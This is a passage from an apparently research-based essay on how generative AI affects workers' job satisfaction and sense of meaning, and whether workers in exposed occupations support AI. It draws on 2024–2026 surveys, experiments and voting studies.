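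The best evidence comes from customer service. Ghosh and colleagues describe research by Waardenburg on an organization that automated the handling of simple customer requests. The employees' remaining work involved more emotional support, which they found more meaningful. But they lost what they called "take-a-breather" tasks, and they were less satisfied because the remaining work was so heavy. People who pasted AI's answers showed the reverse pattern.

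Suppose an employee spends half of each hour on three distressing ten-minute calls and the other half on simple address changes. If software handles the address changes and the employer fills the time with more distressing calls, the employee takes six of them an hour instead of three. The employee may find each call as worthwhile as before, but may also find six an hour too many.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also cites research from the University of Texas at Austin, which found that five minutes of low-effort pauses raised productivity by 7.12%, while longer interruptions such as lunch breaks made it harder to get back to work. This supports short breaks but not necessarily dull tasks such as data entry, since a worker could pause without doing them. The researchers also measured productivity, not well-being.

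Jessica Watrous, a psychologist quoted in the same article, points out that constant repetitive work can burn people out too. So the objection is strongest where dull tasks are already a small part of a demanding job, as they might be for a doctor or counsellor. A payroll clerk who spends seven hours a day on corrections has little need for them as a rest. Much also depends on who controls the time saved. Korean workers who saved more time with AI reported slightly higher satisfaction, and many probably spent some of that time resting. An employer who immediately assigns more difficult work removes that benefit.

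### Opposite effects and outdated averages

The average effect of AI on well-being can be zero even if AI affects most people. Suppose 40% of writers see AI mainly as a collaborator and gain 0.3 points of job satisfaction, 40% see it mainly as a rival and lose 0.3, and the rest don't change. The average change is (0.4 × 0.3) − (0.4 × 0.3) = 0. The average alone would not show that 40% of writers are worse off.

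Researchers could look for this by checking whether satisfaction has become more unequal within exposed occupations. If everyone starts at 7.0, the three groups of writers end up at 7.3, 6.7 and 7.0, so the spread increases but the mean does not. A better test would compare people who called their work meaningful before AI arrived with colleagues who did not. The ICT survey gives some reason to expect those who called their work meaningful to react more strongly.

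People who leave an occupation can also distort its average well-being. If the unhappiest translators quit, surveys of working translators will show satisfaction holding steady or rising. A panel that follows people into their next job or into unemployment avoids this problem if it still counts them as former translators.

The average effect on well-being also stays small while AI takes up little of the working day. Nikolova and colleagues cite figures for early 2026 showing that 32% of surveyed European workers used generative AI for their jobs, but that it accounted for only 1.5% to 2.8% of work hours, depending on the country. If an hour spent with AI were one point less satisfying than other hours, using it for 2% of hours would lower average satisfaction by only 0.02 points. The effect could become visible if people used AI for a much larger share of their hours, even if they felt the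 same about using it.

The way people use AI has changed too. The German panel ended two years before ChatGPT, and Ghosh and colleagues did their interviews when most people knew AI as a chatbot, if they had used it at all. Agents have since made it easier to delegate a whole article, and in the experiments this kind of delegation reduced people's sense of meaning the most. The near-zero averages from earlier years may therefore be too optimistic for people who now delegate most of their writing and too pessimistic for people who use agents only for expense claims.

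## Public support for AI among people whose work is exposed

A worker can dislike what AI does to their own job and still think the country needs more of it, so studies of well-being can't show whether people support AI. It is tempting to assume that professionals will turn against AI once it can do the work they value. That assumption combines three claims:

- Workers in exposed jobs oppose AI more than other people do.
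- People fear that AI will cost them the meaning of their work as well as their income.
- Exposure lowers support for AI more among people whose work is meaningful.

Researchers have tested versions of the claim that workers exposed to AI support it less, with mixed results that mostly don't confirm it. Pollsters have asked people about losing meaning, but sometimes in wording that makes the answers hard to interpret. No published study appears to have tested whether exposure reduces support more among people with meaningful work.

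### How exposed workers see AI

Unease about AI extends far beyond exposed occupations. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 US adults interviewed between 24 and 28 September 2026 think AI is developing too quickly, while a quarter think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. About 19% of US workers are in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed, by Eloundou and colleagues' default scores. Even if all of them thought AI was developing too quickly, they would account for less than a third of the 64%.

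*Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found that 24% of workers in Britain expect to lose from AI in their occupation and 10% expect to gain. These expectations correlate with experts' exposure scores but also depend on education, gender, age and sector. Support for redistribution is about the same among those who expect to lose and those who expect to gain, but the two groups differ on immigration and on investment in education and training.

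In a larger survey led by Florian Stoeckel, YouGov questioned more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries in spring 2025. According to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*, about a third see generative AI as an opportunity for their job, a third as a threat, and a third as both. In the UK, 58% of people who consider themselves working class see a threat to their job security, compared with 32% of those who consider themselves middle or upper class. Most of the newer indices give professional jobs higher exposure scores than manual ones, so if people's sense of threat simply followed exposure, the middle and upper classes would feel more threatened.

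Other surveys show a different pattern. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, uses a British survey from April 2026. Workplace Journal's *Majority of UK workers fear AI will cut jobs, KCL study finds* (2026) reports that 45% of graduate workers and 34% of non-graduates in that survey worried about AI replacing them. This is closer to what exposure scores would predict. Opinion may have changed in a year, or the results may differ because having a degree is not the same as identifying with a class. In the US, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% worry about AI putting someone in their household out of work, with little difference by education.

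Exposed workers also show little sign of a backlash in how they vote. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that people in more exposed occupations in Western Europe are less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. The paper's explanation is that highly exposed workers tend to expect AI to raise their earnings. Some of the association may have little to do with AI, since exposed occupations pay better on average and well-paid people often oppose redistribution anyway.

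### What workers' fear of job loss tracks

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, respondents put the probability of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The average was 25% among people who use generative AI at work and 18% among those who don't. A minority with high estimates pulls these averages up, since 40% of users and 53% of non-users put the probability below 5%.

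Fear rises slightly with exposure. Workers in more exposed occupations put the chance at 21% on average, compared with 16% for those in less exposed ones. Among AI users in the same broad occupational group and with similar demographic characteristics, an extra ten hours of use a week is also associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher.

Hartley and colleagues then split AI users at the median level of fear and compared what the two halves use AI for.

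| Task | Users with more fear | Users with less fear |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Critical thinking | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

Their interpretation is that people become afraid when they watch AI do a core part of their job, and stay calmer when it helps them draft things. The table can't establish this because it doesn't compare people in the same occupation. Programmers may be afraid because of layoffs at technology companies, whatever they have seen AI do. Most people who use AI for writing probably write emails and reports as a small part of some other job, so their low fear is weak evidence of how professional writers feel.

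The European survey seems to contradict the American one on AI users. In the UK, 21% of users see generative AI as a threat to their job security, compared with 48% of non-users. Different survey questions may explain this, since someone can put their chance of losing their job at 25% and still think AI is mainly an opportunity. Some Europeans may also avoid AI because they already see it as a threat.

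To check whether the fears were justified, Hartley and colleagues compared how job postings and layoffs changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed occupations. They used each occupation's exposure to predict its rate of AI use. An occupation with predicted use ten percentage points higher had 2.7% fewer postings relative to other occupations, and the share of its workers moving into unemployment each month was 0.14 percentage points higher. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

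Hartley and colleagues conclude that the fears "are not borne out", but their data don't support so strong a claim. About 1.1% of workers move into unemployment in a normal month, and the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 0.37 percentage points, or about a third. The postings data end in February 2025 and the layoffs data in November 2025, while people surveyed in March 2026 were predicting what would happen by March 2028. When they replaced Eloundou's exposure scores with Anthropic's, postings fell by a statistically significant 11%. They distrust this result because Anthropic's scores depend on actual use, and firms already cutting costs may be the most eager to adopt AI. They accept that their data can't show whether workers are mistaken or are anticipating effects that haven't appeared yet.

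### Experiments on exposure and policy preferences

Political scientists often assume that exposure to a technology makes people feel at risk and therefore want more protection from the government. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes two earlier experiments that tested this by giving people information about automation. In one, by Gallego and colleagues, reading about the risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. In the other, by Zhang, information about automation in general or about the person's own job changed what people believed about the risks but not which policies they wanted.

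In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues had 1,041 working-age people in the UK improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge two opposing arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the other half not to.

People who used ChatGPT did not feel their jobs were at greater risk. They became more positive about AI and less supportive of government limits on its use. Yet they expressed more support for progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left.

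Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who found AI useful expected to benefit but worried about those who wouldn't. They had not registered this explanation before the experiment, so it needs a separate test. Everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account at a time when most people had never used it, so the sample probably left out many people who were wary of AI. The tasks were also generic office work, and a novelist who watches AI write a good chapter might react quite differently from someone who gets help with an email.

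Reading about automation increased people's support for slowing technology down, but using AI reduced their support for restricting it. A worker in an exposed occupation may do both, so their exposure score alone doesn't predict which way their opinion will move.

### Fear of losing meaning as well as income

*The Meaning of Work in the AI Age*, a survey of US adults published by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center on 13 October 2026, asked about meaning most directly. In it, 65% agreed that people would lose purpose and dignity if AI took some of the meaning out of work. Someone who expects AI to make work more meaningful could also agree with that statement, so the 65% reflects how much people think meaning matters, not how many expect to lose it.

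In the survey, 62% of adults expected most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling. But when asked whether AI will make it easier or harder for workers to flourish and live meaningful lives in five years, only 34% said harder, and 26% said easier. Material worries were at least as common, with 83% expecting AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates and 68% expecting most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle.

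Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) covered 1,533 Americans aged 18 to 75 who were employed or loosely attached to the workforce. It ran from 11 to 16 June 2026 and used a panel that Ipsos recruited by randomly sampling addresses. The 1,309 employed respondents chose the statement closest to their view of how AI will affect their job.

| Expected effect on own job | Share of employed respondents |
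|---|---|
| AI will replace it | 6% |
| AI will improve it by helping with some tasks | 34% |
| AI will worsen it by making some tasks harder | 12% |
| AI will worsen it by making it less fulfilling or satisfying | 12% |
| AI won't affect it | 34% |

Twice as many people expect their job to become less fulfilling as expect to lose it. This is the clearest evidence that fear of losing meaning is separate from fear of losing a job. Only a minority seem to have this fear, since nearly three times as many workers expect AI to improve their job. But the 12% who expect less fulfilling work is probably an undercount. People could pick only one statement, so someone who expected a year of tedious work followed by redundancy would have been counted only as expecting to lose their job.

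The 6% figure for people who expect AI to replace them can be consistent with Hartley and colleagues' average of 20%, because someone who sees a one-in-five chance of losing their job would probably not say that AI *will* replace it.

Headlines about the Ipsos survey came from a different question, in which 67% said AI will make the worker experience worse and 30% said it will improve it. The negative statement mentioned lost jobs and pressure to be more productive, and the positive one mentioned less repetitive work and help with challenging tasks. Neither mentioned purpose or fulfilment, so the 67% may include many people who worry only about jobs and workload.

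The Groundwork Collaborative, which sponsored the survey, is a progressive economic policy organization, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse*. The sponsor's politics are a reason to read the questions closely, though they wouldn't bias the sample.

### Does exposure matter more when work is meaningful?

Surveys can show little connection between exposure to AI and support for it even if exposure lowers support among people with meaningful work. Suppose researchers divided workers into four equal groups, by how exposed and how meaningful their jobs are, and asked whether they support wider use of AI. In this invented example, exposure slightly raises support among people with less meaningful jobs and greatly lowers it among people with more meaningful jobs.

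| | Less exposed | More exposed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less meaningful work | 40% | 45% | +5 points |
| More meaningful work | 40% | 30% | −10 points |

Overall, 40% of the less exposed workers and 37.5% of the more exposed workers support AI, so exposure appears to make little difference. The claim about meaningful work concerns the gap between the two rows, which is −15 points. Researchers would estimate it with a regression of this form:

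support = a + b × exposure + c × meaning + d × (exposure × meaning)

If the claim is true, *d* should be negative. Testing this takes a large sample. If Ipsos had divided its 1,309 employed respondents into four equal groups, the margin of error on the gap between the rows would have been about 11 points, so the survey could easily have missed a five-point gap.

Jacobs's four-country survey comes closest to a test. It measures workers' motives, how likely they think AI is to replace them, and how they think AI affects their country's political system. These are imperfect proxies for how meaningful a job is, how exposed it is to AI, and how much the worker supports AI.

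Jacobs found that, at average levels of perceived threat, the workers who care most about pay had the most negative view of AI's political impact, 0.19 standard deviations more negative than average. Workers motivated mainly by purpose were close to the average. Jacobs had expected workers with non-monetary motives to react more strongly to the threat of AI.

People who thought AI was more likely to replace them also had a more favourable view of its political impact. Each additional standard deviation of perceived threat was associated with a view 0.19 standard deviations more favourable among purpose-driven workers, compared with 0.08 among pay-driven workers. This is the opposite of what the claim about meaningful work predicts. Perhaps some people are so impressed by AI that they expect it both to do their job and to improve politics. Among workers who expect AI to replace them, 44% of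 the purpose-driven think it will be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of the pay-driven.

Jacobs also found that people who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry had a more negative view of its political impact, and that this association was steeper among workers with non-monetary motives. Among people expecting severe harm, purpose-driven workers were 0.98 standard deviations more negative than average and pay-driven workers were 0.84 more negative.

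This supports the claim, but only weakly. The gap is only 0.14 standard deviations, and Jacobs introduced the industry measure after the results for people's own jobs appeared to contradict the hypothesis. People who rate AI's effects negatively on one question also tend to do so on others, as Jacobs partly acknowledges.

### Jobs the public wants people to do

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 US adults to rate other workers' occupations from a list of 940, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person considered the AI available at the time, then an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. The paper's abstract, reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), gives a total of 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation.

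The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with the AI available at the time and 58% with an imagined, more capable AI. Much of the opposition seems to depend on how well AI works, and may fade as it improves. Better performance made no difference for a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, because people considered any use of AI in them morally wrong.

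Some of these jobs are certainly meaningful, and clergy came top of PayScale's ranking. But the protected occupations share care, emotional work, public speaking and spiritual leadership, which mostly belong to the social side of meaning and tend to have lower exposure scores. Originality and craft, which belong to the side more exposed to generative AI, aren't among the shared features. The public may therefore be less protective of novelists and designers than of priests.

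The objection may also have little to do with workers. People could oppose an AI childminder because they think a child needs human affection, without considering whether childminders find their work fulfilling. Friis and Riley's results show that people care about more than performance, but they don't show that people want to protect meaningful work for workers' sake.

### Lost status and populist voting

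Research on earlier automation gives reason to expect a political backlash even where workers keep their income. In the literature Jacobs reviews, workers exposed to automation have tended to move towards right-wing populist parties. Welfare payments have not reliably prevented this. If people cared only about money, we would expect them to vote for parties that promise redistribution, but right-wing populist parties often don't support more generous welfare.

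Gidron and Hall, and later Kurer, explain the puzzle with loss of status. A skilled worker may keep their wage, or receive benefits that replace it, and still feel that society no longer respects people like them. Parties that promise to restore an older order can appeal to that feeling, which benefit payments can't address. The same could apply to a translator or illustrator whose profession loses its standing.

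Evidence of backlash over lost status would not show that people were reacting to lost meaning, because work can have either without the other. A bank manager, for example, might lose prestige without ever having found the job very meaningful.

So far, AI's political effects don't resemble those of earlier automation. In Western Europe, exposed workers are less likely than others to support the populist right. In the United States, *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and finds that AI adoption increased the Democratic vote share, partly because local economic conditions improved. Jacobs finds no clear relation between the perceived threat of AI and voting for right-wing or populist parties, whatever workers' motives. The British part of the survey gives the theory some support, because people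 who expect AI to harm jobs in their industry are more likely to think the political and economic system is "rigged", especially if status or purpose matters most to them.

The theory of status loss concerns people who have already lost standing, and most exposed professions have barely begun to lose it. Voting patterns from a period when AI mostly made professionals more productive are a poor guide to what would happen if it made many of them redundant.

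### Other reasons for opposing AI

If surveys found that exposed professionals were turning against AI, the reason might be fear for their income rather than loss of meaning. Someone whose job supports a family has a good reason to oppose AI even if the job is dull. To separate the two motives, researchers would have to ask people whether they would still object if they kept their full pay.

Distrust of companies could also explain opposition to AI. In the Ipsos survey, 51% think the benefits of AI at work will go only or mostly to business owners and executives, and 6% think they will go only or mostly to workers. In the British survey, according to Workplace Journal, 65% expect the economic gains to go to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expect everyone to share them fairly. People who expect owners and investors to get most of the gains could oppose AI without feeling that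 it threatens anything they value in their own work. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that beliefs about who wins and loses will determine whether political parties can exploit the issue.

Partisanship could also create a misleading link between exposure and opposition. According to AP-NORC, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. *The Politics of AI* finds that Democrats work in more exposed occupations than Republicans do. Suppose 60% of exposed workers and 50% of other workers are Democrats, and the rest are Republicans. With AP-NORC's figures, about 67% of the exposed workers and 65% of the others would say AI is developing too quickly, even if exposure had no effect on opinion.

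Fear of AI may be becoming more partisan. *The Politics of AI* finds no clear partisan difference in perceived risk of losing one's job through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points in early 2026. But AP-NORC finds that about eight in ten adults want the government to give high priority to protecting workers, with similar shares in both parties.

Many exposed professionals are also keen users of AI, which weakens opposition to it. Groundwork Collaborative's *New Groundwork Polling Shows Workers Not Sold on AI in the Workplace* reports that 54% of white-collar workers use AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) finds that nearly half of workers with a college degree think AI will improve their job, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less. In the Elon survey, 46% of people who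 use language models at work say doing their job better is a very or extremely important reason for using them, about twice the share who say the same of a raise or promotion. People who care about doing their work well may be among AI's more willing users.

People who like AI at work aren't necessarily optimistic about its effects on others. Young and Mendez report in *What workers are saying about AI* that workers are much less negative about AI in their own line of work than about its effect on the workforce as a whole, and that AI users are more positive about their own field than workers in general. Yet in the Elon survey, 80% of adults who had used a language model in the previous week expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, nearly the same share as among all adults (83%).
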